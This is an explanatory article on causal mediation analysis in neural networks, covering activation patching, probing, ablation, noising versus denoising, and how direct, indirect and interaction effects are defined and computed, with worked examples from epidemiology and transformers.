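# Causal mediation analysis in neural networks: how activation patching locates information and where it relies on linearity

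## What it means to locate information inside a neural network

Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. For example, it can estimate how much of a drug's effect on stroke risk comes from lowering blood pressure. Researchers have borrowed the method to study neural networks, where the cause is the network's input, the outcome is its output, and the mediator is an internal part, such as a neuron or a layer. They usually use activation patching, in which they copy the numbers that one part produces on one input into a run on another input and see how the output changes.

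Causal mediation analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026) describes the whole field as a search for mediators between input and output. One goal it lists is localisation, which means finding where in a model an ability sits, without necessarily understanding the parts that implement it. A claim such as "the model stores this fact in these layers" usually rests on an intervention such as activation patching. The meaning of that claim depends on how the network computes its output and which steps of that computation are linear.

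### From tokens to logits

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

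From here on the model keeps one running vector per token position, and every layer changes that vector only by adding something to it. The running vector is the residual stream, and the standard account of it comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer has two parts, an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If h stands for the residual stream as it enters the layer, then

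h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. At the end, the stream is the original token vector plus the output of every attention part and every MLP. That sum is exact, but its terms are not independent of each other. A late MLP computes its term from a stream that already contains the earlier terms, so a change in one early layer can alter many later ones.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and whose outputs are added together. A head moves information between token positions. At each position, it computes weights for that position and the earlier ones, then uses them to form a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output at position i as the sum of aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W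 over positions j up to and including i, where xⱼ is the vector at position j, W is a fixed matrix and aᵢⱼ is the weight. With the weights held fixed, the head is a linear function of the vectors. But the weights are computed from the same vectors, so the head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. To compute the weights, the head scores how well position i matches each position j and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one.

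An MLP computes W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ separately at each position, where the W's are matrices and the b's are constant vectors. W₁ expands the vector h, typically to about four times as many entries as the residual stream has. The activation function σ then acts on each entry separately, and the resulting entries are the MLP's neurons. ReLU, a simple choice of σ, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without σ, the MLP would reduce to multiplication by a single matrix plus a constant vector.

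Formulas often leave out one more nonlinear step, layer normalisation. Modern transformers apply it before each block. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result by learned constants. Ferrando and colleagues point out that this amounts to multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant if the standard deviation is treated as fixed. But the standard deviation depends on the residual stream, which a patch alters. Some models, including Llama 2, skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square, which also depends on the stream.

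After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the unembedding is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can split each logit into a sum with one term per attention head and one per MLP, if they ignore the last layer normalisation. Heads, MLPs and neurons all count as components for patching because each has an activation (the numbers it produces on a given input) that a researcher can overwrite.

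### Information that is present but not used

Probing, which Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*, is an older way to look for information in a network without intervening on it. The researcher runs a model on many sentences, saves the activations at some layer, and trains a second, usually much smaller model (the probe) on them to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about the property.

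Probing doesn't test whether later layers use the information the probe finds, because the original model isn't involved once the researcher has saved the activations. The probe learns whatever helps it predict the property. It may also learn to compute the property itself rather than read it from the activations. Belinkov reports that Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only memorise. Nonlinear probes tended to be nearly as accurate on the random labels as on the real ones, so their high accuracy was weak evidence about the model.

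In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe could recover a property that the model didn't need for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One training set contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of them, so tense could not help with any answer. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest model's sentence vectors with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, the accuracy was 82.4%. Much of the information seems to have come from pretrained word vectors, since accuracy was only 60% when the same kind of model started from random ones.

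So the probe finds things that the task never called for. To see what a model does use, one has to change something and watch the behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by erasure. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed from the activations the directions that the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they let the model finish its computation. The model was BERT, which predicts words from their context, and the results for two properties came out very differently:

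| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% (59.25%) | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34% (31.76%) | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% |

A probe can detect where phrases begin from BERT's representations, but BERT predicts words just as well when that information is removed. It evidently does need part-of-speech information. BERT's accuracy in this test was high because it could see the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts still lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

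The same experiment also shows a weakness of erasure. Removing dependency labels (the grammatical relation of each word to another) cut word prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 7.05%, and Elazar and colleagues count these labels among the properties BERT needs. But the removal took out 738 directions, and removing 738 random ones cut accuracy to 12.31%, so most of the damage did not depend on what the directions represented. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) states the general requirement that a removal must eliminate the property completely and leave everything else intact. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that even a clean removal that changes nothing does not prove that the model ignores the property, because another pathway may hold a second copy.

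Patching replaces an activation with one that the same network produced on another input, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which directions to delete. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both patching and probing on a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes. A vision transformer handles squares of an image much as a language model handles tokens. This one also has an extra token, called CLS, which gathers evidence from the whole image for the final answer.

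Huang and Chang took an image with two shapes and a copy with one of them missing. They copied the activation of the shape common to both images from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. In the middle layers this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count only poorly from the shape tokens. In the final layers probes recovered the count from those tokens with over 90% accuracy, but the patch had no effect. Probe accuracy for the CLS token was also above 90% by the middle layers, yet patching it had no effect until the last ones. Huang and Chang suggest, tentatively, that by the final layers attention has stopped passing information from the shape tokens to the CLS token. The experiment used one small model and artificial images, though the pattern held across 20 image pairs. It does show that probe accuracy can be high where an activation has no effect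 on the answer and low where it has a large effect.

### What a patch locates

When researchers conclude from a patch that a component "carries the information", they mean only that its activation differs between two prompts and that replacing its activation in one run with its activation from the other changes the output. The claim is always relative to that pair of prompts.

What activation patching locates depends on how the two prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that register the language. These may be quite different parts, since the model could well recall the fact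 in the same way in both languages. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" would locate the parts that determine which attribute of the Colosseum the model recalls.

Activation patching cannot detect what the two prompts have in common. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching finds components that respond to Merkel as opposed to Biden, but it will not find a component that makes the model answer with a country, however important, because that component's activation is the same in both runs. A null result therefore means "no effect for this contrast", and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against generalizing any patching result to prompts unlike the ones in the experiment.

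A positive result does not show that the information originates in the component, since a late component's activation reflects whatever earlier ones passed to it. Barez and colleagues add that transformers often hold the same information in several places, so a component with a strong effect may be a small part of the mechanism. They also point out that knowing where the information is does not explain how the model represents or computes it there.

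### Linear, affine, additive

Activation patching does not require the network to be linear. The researcher reruns the real network, nonlinear steps included, with one activation changed, and measures the result. Linearity becomes an issue when someone does arithmetic with the results, for example by adding the effects of patching two components separately to predict the effect of patching both.

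Suppose two components have activations that are single numbers, a and b, each 0 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and the output is 2a + 3b. This function is linear, which means that doubling both inputs doubles the output, and the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their outputs. Changing a alone from 0 to 1 raises the output by 2, changing b alone raises it by 3, and changing both raises it by 5. The function 2a + 3b − 4 is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. The constant cancels when we subtract one output from another, so the effects are still 2, 3 and 5. These effects are additive because the joint effect equals the sum of the separate ones.

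A neuron in an MLP would pass the affine function through a ReLU. With both inputs at 0 the function's value is −4, with only a at 1 it is −2, with only b at 1 it is −1, and with both at 1 it is 1. The ReLU turns these into 0, 0, 0 and 1. Changing a or b alone has no effect, but changing both raises the output by 1. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, here 1 − (0 + 0) = 1.

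Effects can be additive without being linear. If the output were 2a² + 3b, the joint effect of changing a and b would be the sum of their separate effects, but raising a from 0 to 1 would add 2 to the output, while raising it from 0 to 2 would add 8 rather than 4. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the interaction between a transformer component and the routes around it is zero if the rest of the computation is affine over the range the patch covers, or if the two enter that computation as separate terms, as a and b do here.

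In work on patching, then, "linearity" can refer to any of four separate properties:

1. The effects of different components add, so that patching two of them together changes the output by the sum of what each patch does alone.
2. The output responds in proportion as one activation moves from its value on one prompt to its value on the other.
3. The output measure is a linear function of the residual stream, as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one mostly is, according to Heimersheim and Nanda.
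4. A concept occupies a linear direction or subspace in the space of activations, a hypothesis for which Barez and colleagues report both supporting evidence and counterexamples.

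## Direct, indirect and interaction effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or make the drug work better or worse. So the drug can affect recovery both directly and through aspirin intake, which is the mediator.

Which effect one needs depends on the decision. The drug's total effect, the difference in recovery with and without the drug, shows whether it helps patients who keep using aspirin as they do now. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin alongside the drug needs the drug's effect at a fixed aspirin dose, once with aspirin and once without. Pearl calls this a controlled direct effect, and there is one for every dose. The manufacturer would like to eliminate the headaches and wants to know whether the drug would still work. Patients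 would then take only the aspirin they take anyway, which varies from patient to patient. The manufacturer therefore needs the drug's effect when each patient keeps to that amount, which Pearl calls the natural direct effect.

The natural and controlled direct effects can differ for the same person. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when she is on a drug, and the drug works for her only in combination with aspirin. Her natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing if her aspirin intake stays at zero, its level without the drug. Her controlled direct effect is not zero if her aspirin intake is fixed at any dose that makes the drug work.

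The indirect effect has to be measured differently, because no variable can be held constant to block the direct route. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as she would have taken while on the drug. Any change in her condition must then come from the aspirin.

### Multiplying coefficients

Social scientists were estimating indirect effects long before anyone defined them this way. They used a pair of regressions, a method that Baron and Kenny made popular in 1986, though VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, lists several earlier proposals. Leaving out background variables such as age, the fitted equations are

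m = β₀ + β₁x

y = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂m

where x is the treatment, m the mediator and y the outcome. The direct effect is θ₁ and the indirect effect is the product β₁θ₂. If the drug leads patients to take two more tablets a week, and each weekly tablet adds 3 points to a recovery score, the indirect effect is 6 points. Epidemiologists more often fit the outcome equation with and without the mediator and see how far the coefficient of x falls. With linear regressions fitted by least squares, the fall always equals β₁θ₂. With logistic regression, which is common for yes-or-no outcomes, the two answers generally differ.

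Multiplying the coefficients is valid only if a tablet of aspirin has the same effect with the drug as without it. If aspirin strengthens the drug, the outcome equation needs another term, θ₃xm. For this case, VanderWeele gives a direct effect of θ₁ + θ₃β₀ and an indirect effect of β₁(θ₂ + θ₃) when x goes from 0 to 1. The coefficient θ₃ appears in both, and it isn't obvious that it should enter the indirect effect in full. Settling that requires definitions that don't start from a regression.

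### Four outcomes

Robins and Greenland defined the pure direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate it in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2014) with a trial in which smokers quit, and both their blood pressure and their risk of a heart attack fall. The pure direct effect is the part of the fall in risk that does not come through blood pressure. It is found by comparing the risk with and without quitting, while holding blood pressure in both cases at what it would have been without quitting.

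Write a for the treatment and a′ for the baseline, here the drug and no drug. M(a) is the value the mediator takes under treatment and M(a′) its value at baseline. Y(x, m) is the outcome with treatment x and mediator m. Y(a) is short for Y(a, M(a)), since the treatment brings its own mediator value with it, and Y(a′) is short for Y(a′, M(a′)). Two settings of the treatment and two of the mediator make four outcomes:

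| Outcome | Drug | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a′) | no | as much as without the drug |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | no | as much as with the drug |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | yes | as much as without the drug |
| Y(a) | yes | as much as with the drug |

All the effects are differences between these:

- total effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)
- pure direct effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)
- pure indirect effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
- total indirect effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
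- interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The pure indirect effect is the change in output when only the mediator changes and everything else stays at baseline. The total indirect effect is the part of the treatment's effect that disappears when the mediator returns to its baseline value while the treatment stays on. Epidemiologists often call the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect the mediated interaction. It has the same form as the interaction between two components that feed a ReLU, with all the paths around the mediator in place of the second component.

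If we add the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the interaction, both mixed outcomes cancel and Y(a) − Y(a′) is left:

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction

The pure indirect effect and the interaction add up to Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), which is the total indirect effect. The identities hold for any function Y, linear or not, because they only rearrange four of its values.

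If Y = 2x + 3m + 4xm and the treatment raises both x and m from 0 to 1, the four outcomes are Y(a′) = 0, Y(a′, M(a)) = 3, Y(a, M(a′)) = 2 and Y(a) = 9.

| Effect | Calculation | With 4xm | Without 4xm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(a) − Y(a′) | 9 | 5 |
| Pure direct | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 2 | 2 |
| Pure indirect | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | 3 | 3 |
| Interaction | total − pure direct − pure indirect | 4 | 0 |
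| Total indirect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 7 | 3 |

Without the product term, the total effect of 5 is exactly the sum of a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 3, and both definitions of the indirect effect give the same value. With the product term, the total is 9, and 4 of those points appear only when the treatment and the mediator change together. The share of the effect that passes through the mediator is then a third under one definition and seven ninths under the other.

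The interaction can even be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone, so both pure effects are zero even though taking the drug works. If x is the drug and m is the activated proteins, this can be written as Y = 4xm, with a total effect of 4 and a total indirect effect of 4.

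Interactions can also be negative. Let the outcome be 1 if either x or m is 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing the mediator alone produces the full effect of 1, and so does changing the treatment alone, which makes the interaction 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The total indirect effect is zero because putting the mediator back to 0 while the treatment is on doesn't change the outcome. Someone looking only at that number would conclude that the mediator doesn't matter, although it is enough to produce the outcome by itself.

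The pure direct effect also depends on the mediator's starting value. Suppose Y = 2x + 3m + 4xm as before, but the treatment raises m from 1 to 2. The four outcomes become 3, 6, 9 and 16. The pure indirect effect is still 3 and the interaction still 4, but the pure direct effect rises from 2 to 6 because the mediator is already at 1 without the treatment. VanderWeele therefore splits the total effect into four parts, separating a controlled direct effect from the extra that the mediator's baseline value contributes. With the mediator held at 0, the controlled direct effect is 2 and the extra is 4. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general formula for the extra part, called the reference interaction, and notes that the level at which the mediator is held is arbitrary. A "pure" direct effect therefore excludes interaction due to the change in the mediator but includes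 any interaction with its starting value.

### Two effects with one name

Pearl adopted Robins and Greenland's definition of the direct effect and renamed it "natural". His natural indirect effect keeps the treatment at baseline and changes only the mediator, so it is the pure indirect effect, 3 in the example. VanderWeele's natural indirect effect, Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)), keeps the treatment on, so it is the total indirect effect, 7 in the example. Because both call Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) the natural direct effect, a reader can take the direct effect from one and the indirect effect from the other without noticing the mismatch.

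VanderWeele's direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect (2 + 7 = 9), whereas Pearl's fall 4 points short. VanderWeele's add up only because his indirect effect includes the interaction, which could equally be included in the direct effect. The total direct effect, Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)), is 6 here, and adding Pearl's indirect effect of 3 also gives 9.

The double meaning of "natural indirect effect" has carried over into work on neural networks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the term in VanderWeele's sense and explain in a footnote that Pearl's natural indirect effect is their "pure indirect effect". Using "pure" and "total" instead of "natural" reduces the risk of confusion.

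The interaction arises only if the treatment changes the mediator and also acts through the direct route. Its dependence on the mediator could be a reason to assign it to the indirect effect, and so to treat the total indirect effect as the real one, but the same reasoning would assign it to the direct effect.

The symmetry is clear if we swap the labels, so that the drug is the baseline and its withdrawal is the treatment. The new pure indirect effect starts from Y(a) and changes only the mediator, which gives Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a), or minus the old total indirect effect. The new total indirect effect, Y(a′) − Y(a′, M(a)), is minus the old pure one. The interaction does not change, because the swap exchanges Y(a) with Y(a′) and the two mixed outcomes with each other, and the two terms in each pair have the same sign in the formula.

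In the example, going from 1 back to 0 gives a total effect of −9 and a total indirect effect of −3. The pure direct effect is Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a) = 3 − 9 = −6, the pure indirect effect is −7, and the interaction is 4. These three still add up to the total effect, since −6 − 7 + 4 = −9.

Pearl proves a version of this as a theorem. The total effect of going from baseline to treatment equals the pure indirect effect of that change minus the pure direct effect of the reverse change, here 3 − (−6) = 9. He adds that in a linear model each effect is proportional to the change in x, so reversing the change only flips the effect's sign. The total effect is then the sum of the direct and indirect effects of the forward change. This doesn't hold in the example with the product term, where the forward direct effect is 2 but the reverse one is −6 instead of −2.

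The indirect effect therefore depends on which state is the baseline. When studying a drug, nearly everyone would use no drug as the baseline. But with two prompts, one about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, either could be the baseline.

### Why mediation is hard to estimate in people

A randomised trial estimates the averages of two of the four outcomes, Y(a) and Y(a′), from its two groups. The mixed outcomes are harder to observe. To observe Y(a′, M(a)) for a patient, one must know how much aspirin she would take on the drug, and then give her that much without the drug. Pearl points out that the only way to learn this amount is to put her on the drug, and then she no longer belongs in the untreated group.

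Testing everyone twice is rarely feasible. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, where each participant receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions, because it randomises the treatment but not the mediator.

Researchers therefore rely on assumptions. VanderWeele lists four, all about confounders, which are variables that influence two others and so create a misleading association between them:

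1. The analysis accounts for all confounders of treatment and outcome.
2. It accounts for all confounders of mediator and outcome.
3. It accounts for all confounders of treatment and mediator.
4. The treatment does not itself affect any confounder of mediator and outcome.

Randomising the treatment deals with the first and third but not the second, and VanderWeele gives an example of how misleading the results can then be. In a randomised trial, cognitive behavioural therapy reduced symptoms of depression three months later, but people in the therapy group were also taking more antidepressants, so the therapy might have worked only by getting people to take the drugs. The standard regressions made antidepressants look harmful and the therapy's direct effect larger than its total effect. Antidepressant use had not been randomised, and VanderWeele writes that the people taking the drugs were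 almost certainly in harder circumstances, such as a bereavement or a failing relationship.

With the right assumptions, group data are enough. For a treatment without confounding, Pearl's formulas for the average pure effects are

pure direct effect = Σₘ [E(Y | a, m) − E(Y | a′, m)] · P(m | a′)

pure indirect effect = Σₘ E(Y | a′, m) · [P(m | a) − P(m | a′)]

where E(Y | a, m) is the average outcome among people with treatment a and mediator value m, P(m | a) is the share of treated people with that mediator value, and the sum runs over all mediator values. The first formula averages the drug's effect at each aspirin level, weighting each level by how common it is among untreated patients. The second leaves the drug out and only changes how many people take aspirin.

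Suppose 20% of patients take aspirin without the drug and 70% with it, and the recovery rates are as follows:

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 30% | 40% |
| With the drug | 50% | 80% |

The pure direct effect is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24 percentage points. The pure indirect effect is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, because an additional 50% of patients take aspirin and aspirin alone raises recovery by 10 points. Overall recovery rises from 32% to 71%, a total effect of 39 points. The remaining 10 points are the interaction effect.

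These calculations depend on an assumption that no trial can check. The formula for the direct effect treats the 20% who take aspirin anyway as if they would respond to drug plus aspirin like everybody else, but they may have chronic pain and recover badly whatever they take. Randomising both the drug and the aspirin would remove the confounding from the four recovery rates, but it still wouldn't show how the drug works in those who would have taken aspirin without it. The assumption is that Y(a, m) is statistically independent of M(a′), possibly after adjusting for measured variables such as chronic pain. It is called cross-world independence because Y(a, m) describes a world in which the patient receives the drug and M(a′) describes one in which the same patient doesn't.

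Richardson and Rotnitzky stress that no randomised experiment could observe both, even in principle. They see this as a departure from the rule that causal claims should be reducible to possible experiments, "no causation without manipulation". Epidemiologists disagree about how much this matters. Naimi et al. (2014) describe a long-standing debate over whether natural effects are worth estimating in population health.

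### What changes with a network

In a neural network, researchers can measure Y(a′, M(a)) directly by patching the mediator's activation from a run on prompt a into a run on prompt a′. They don't have to guess what the mediator would have been. The first run also doesn't affect the second, whereas a course of drugs might have lasting effects on a patient. Vaidyanathan and colleagues obtain all four outcomes from four forward passes (computations from input to output), two ordinary and two patched.

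Every layer before the mediator in a transformer depends on the prompt. Through the residual stream, it influences both the mediator and, without going through the mediator, the later layers. The earlier layers are therefore confounders of mediator and outcome that the treatment affects, which the fourth assumption forbids. In studies of people, such confounders would normally make it impossible to separate the direct and indirect effects. Researchers can still separate them in a network because they set the mediator's value themselves. For a given pair of prompts the effects are exact, and sampling error returns only when someone generalises from a set of prompt pairs to others.

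The interaction in Y = 2x + 3m + 4xm is 4 even when every outcome is known exactly, so it is not an estimation error that better access to the outcomes could remove. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, object that analysts often treat the interaction as a nuisance, and argue that it can carry useful clinical and biological information. In transformers, it can be large enough to change which components look important.

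Measuring the interaction requires both patched runs. The two ordinary runs and Y(a′, M(a)) give only the total effect and the pure indirect effect, which are 9 and 3 in the example. The remaining 6 points could be all direct effect, all interaction or any mixture of the two, and separating them requires Y(a, M(a′)).

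## How an activation patch is run

Activation patching takes two prompts and three runs of the model. The first two runs are ordinary, one on each prompt. In the third, the model processes one of the prompts again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one it had on the other prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure with two prompts about landmarks:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris".
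2. Choose a component to patch, for example the MLP in layer 10.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the component's activation.
4. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt. When the computation reaches layer 10, overwrite the MLP's output with the saved one and let the run continue.
5. Compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an ordinary run on the Colosseum prompt.
6. Repeat for the other components of interest.

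If the MLP in layer 10 carries information about which landmark the prompt names, the patch should raise the model's output for "Paris" relative to "Rome". The patched run's output usually lies between those of the two ordinary runs.

Before the patch, the model computes the same activations as in the ordinary Colosseum run. After it, the model computes each layer from a residual stream that mixes Colosseum and Louvre activations, so later heads may attend to different tokens and later neurons may switch on or off. When the patched component is an attention head, the other heads in its layer keep their ordinary outputs because they read the stream before the patched head adds to it. Activations at earlier token positions don't change either, because heads read only from their own position and the ones before it.

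The saved activation replaces the old one rather than being added to it. For instance, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) overwrites a head's result just before the model multiplies it by the head's output matrix. Because the matrix is fixed, this amounts to replacing the head's output.

### Sweeping over the model

A single patch tests one component, so researchers usually sweep over many and plot the effects as a grid. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that many patching studies use, has 144 attention heads, so patching each head at all token positions together takes 144 runs. Patching each head at each position separately takes 1,440 runs for a ten-token prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with larger units, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, then moving on to heads, MLPs or neurons where the first sweep finds an effect.

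Replacing the residual stream at one position replaces everything the model has computed there so far. Replacing it at every position of a layer would make the rest of the run identical to the Louvre run. Patching one position at a time therefore shows where in the sentence the relevant difference is at that layer.

For the patch to work, the positions in the two prompts have to correspond. If "Colosseum" and "Louvre" split into different numbers of tokens, the word "is" has a different position in each prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) avoids the problem by replacing words only with others that have the same number of tokens.

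Positions can sometimes be matched in more than one reasonable way. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, patched the residual stream at the line break after each option in a multiple-choice question. In one experiment, the corrupted prompt had the correct answer's text under a different letter, so they could match options by text or by letter. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, matching by text restored 70% of the gap in the correct answer's logit, and matching by letter restored 18%. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71% and 91%. Someone who tried only one kind of matching would have reached a different conclusion about what these positions contain.

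Controls help to show what an effect depends on. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, which studies models that infer a rule from examples in the prompt, repeats each patch with two controls. The first uses saved activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens. The second patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The paper attributes an effect to the circuit only if it is larger than the effect of either control.

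### Other names, and ablation

Activation patching has several other names. "Interchange intervention" is the same operation, with "base" for the prompt whose run the researcher alters. "Resample ablation" usually means putting corrupted activations into a clean run. "Causal tracing" can mean any patching in the opposite direction, from clean to corrupted, or only the version that corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against that name because of the confusion. Zhang and Nanda define "activation patching" itself as putting clean activations into a corrupted run, while other papers use it for both directions. It is safest to check which prompt supplied the saved activation.

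Zero ablation and mean ablation need no second prompt. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts. Zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a head adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, later layers may rely on that vector, and setting the head's output to zero removes it along with anything specific to the prompt. Mean ablation leaves that vector in place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both mean ablation and patching from another prompt delete only information that varies across the prompts.

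Ablation finds more components than patching from a matched prompt but is less specific. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it might make a model less likely to follow "dog" with "is" rather than "are", although the neuron has nothing to do with grammar in general. Patching from "The keys" into "The key" finds only neurons that respond to the difference between singular and plural, and can miss others that the task needs.

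Mean ablation also does not fit the scheme of four outcomes. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, its mean is 0.5, which none of the prompts produces. No baseline prompt a′ then gives an M(a′) equal to the inserted value, so mean ablation defines neither a pure indirect effect nor an interaction, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues note.

### Denoising and noising

Let a be the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a′ the corrupted one, which serves as the baseline. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, and noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. Each direction supplies one of the two mixed outcomes:

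| | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the patched run | corrupted | clean |
| Inserted activation | clean | corrupted |
| Result of the patched run | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Ordinary run for comparison | Y(a′) | Y(a) |
| Effect | pure indirect effect | total indirect effect |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this for transformers by splitting the residual stream just after the component into two parts. One part, h, is the component's own output, and the other, r, is everything else in the stream. If Φ(r, h) is the model's output and a prime marks the corrupted values, then

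denoising effect = Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′)

noising effect = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′)

The component changes by the same amount in both lines, but the rest of the network runs on the corrupted input in the first and the clean input in the second. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the interaction.

Suppose the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the output is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", which is 3 on the Colosseum prompt and −1 on the Louvre prompt. Denoising one MLP raises the output from −1 to 0, and noising it lowers the output from 3 to 1. The pure indirect effect is therefore 1, the total indirect effect is 2 and the interaction is 1. The total effect is 4, so the MLP's share is a quarter if only denoising is reported and half if only noising is reported.

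Papers don't always make clear which effect they report. The survey by Mueller and colleagues defines the indirect effect as the output of an ordinary run minus the output of the same run with the mediator changed. This formula gives the total indirect effect if the ordinary run is on the clean prompt, and the pure indirect effect with its sign reversed if it is on the corrupted prompt. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, noising is now the default way to measure a component's importance in transformers.

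These two prompts are similar enough that either could be the clean one, so copying a Louvre activation into the Colosseum run can count as noising or denoising. The labels matter more when only one prompt requires the behaviour.

Neither direction assumes that any part of the network is linear, and Mueller and colleagues note that causal mediation analysis in general doesn't require linearity. The measured effect is exact for one component, one pair of prompts and one output measure. It doesn't show what would happen if the activation moved only halfway, or if the researcher also patched a second component. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) say in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time generally can't determine whether a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still do so if an earlier head changed.

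Even when the effect of a patch is measured exactly, the model may be in an unusual state, because the patched run combines activations from two prompts and there may be no single prompt that produces them together. Heimersheim and Nanda think that patching from a real prompt tends to keep the model closer to its normal states than ablation does, which is one reason they prefer it.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt

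The contrast between the prompts determines what a patch can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda show that one prompt allows several contrasts. Their example is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The second column below lists the two names in the first sentence, followed by the name of the giver.

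| Change | Names in the prompt | Correct answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | John, Mary; John | Mary | |
| Replace names but keep the pattern | John, Alice; John | Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| | Alice, Mary; Alice | Mary | |
| | Alice, Bob; Alice | Bob | |
| Change who gives | John, Mary; Mary | John | The name and the position of the indirect object |
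| Exchange the two names throughout | Mary, John; Mary | John | The name of the indirect object, but not its position |
| Change one name so that none repeats | John, Mary; Alice | none | What depends on a name being repeated |
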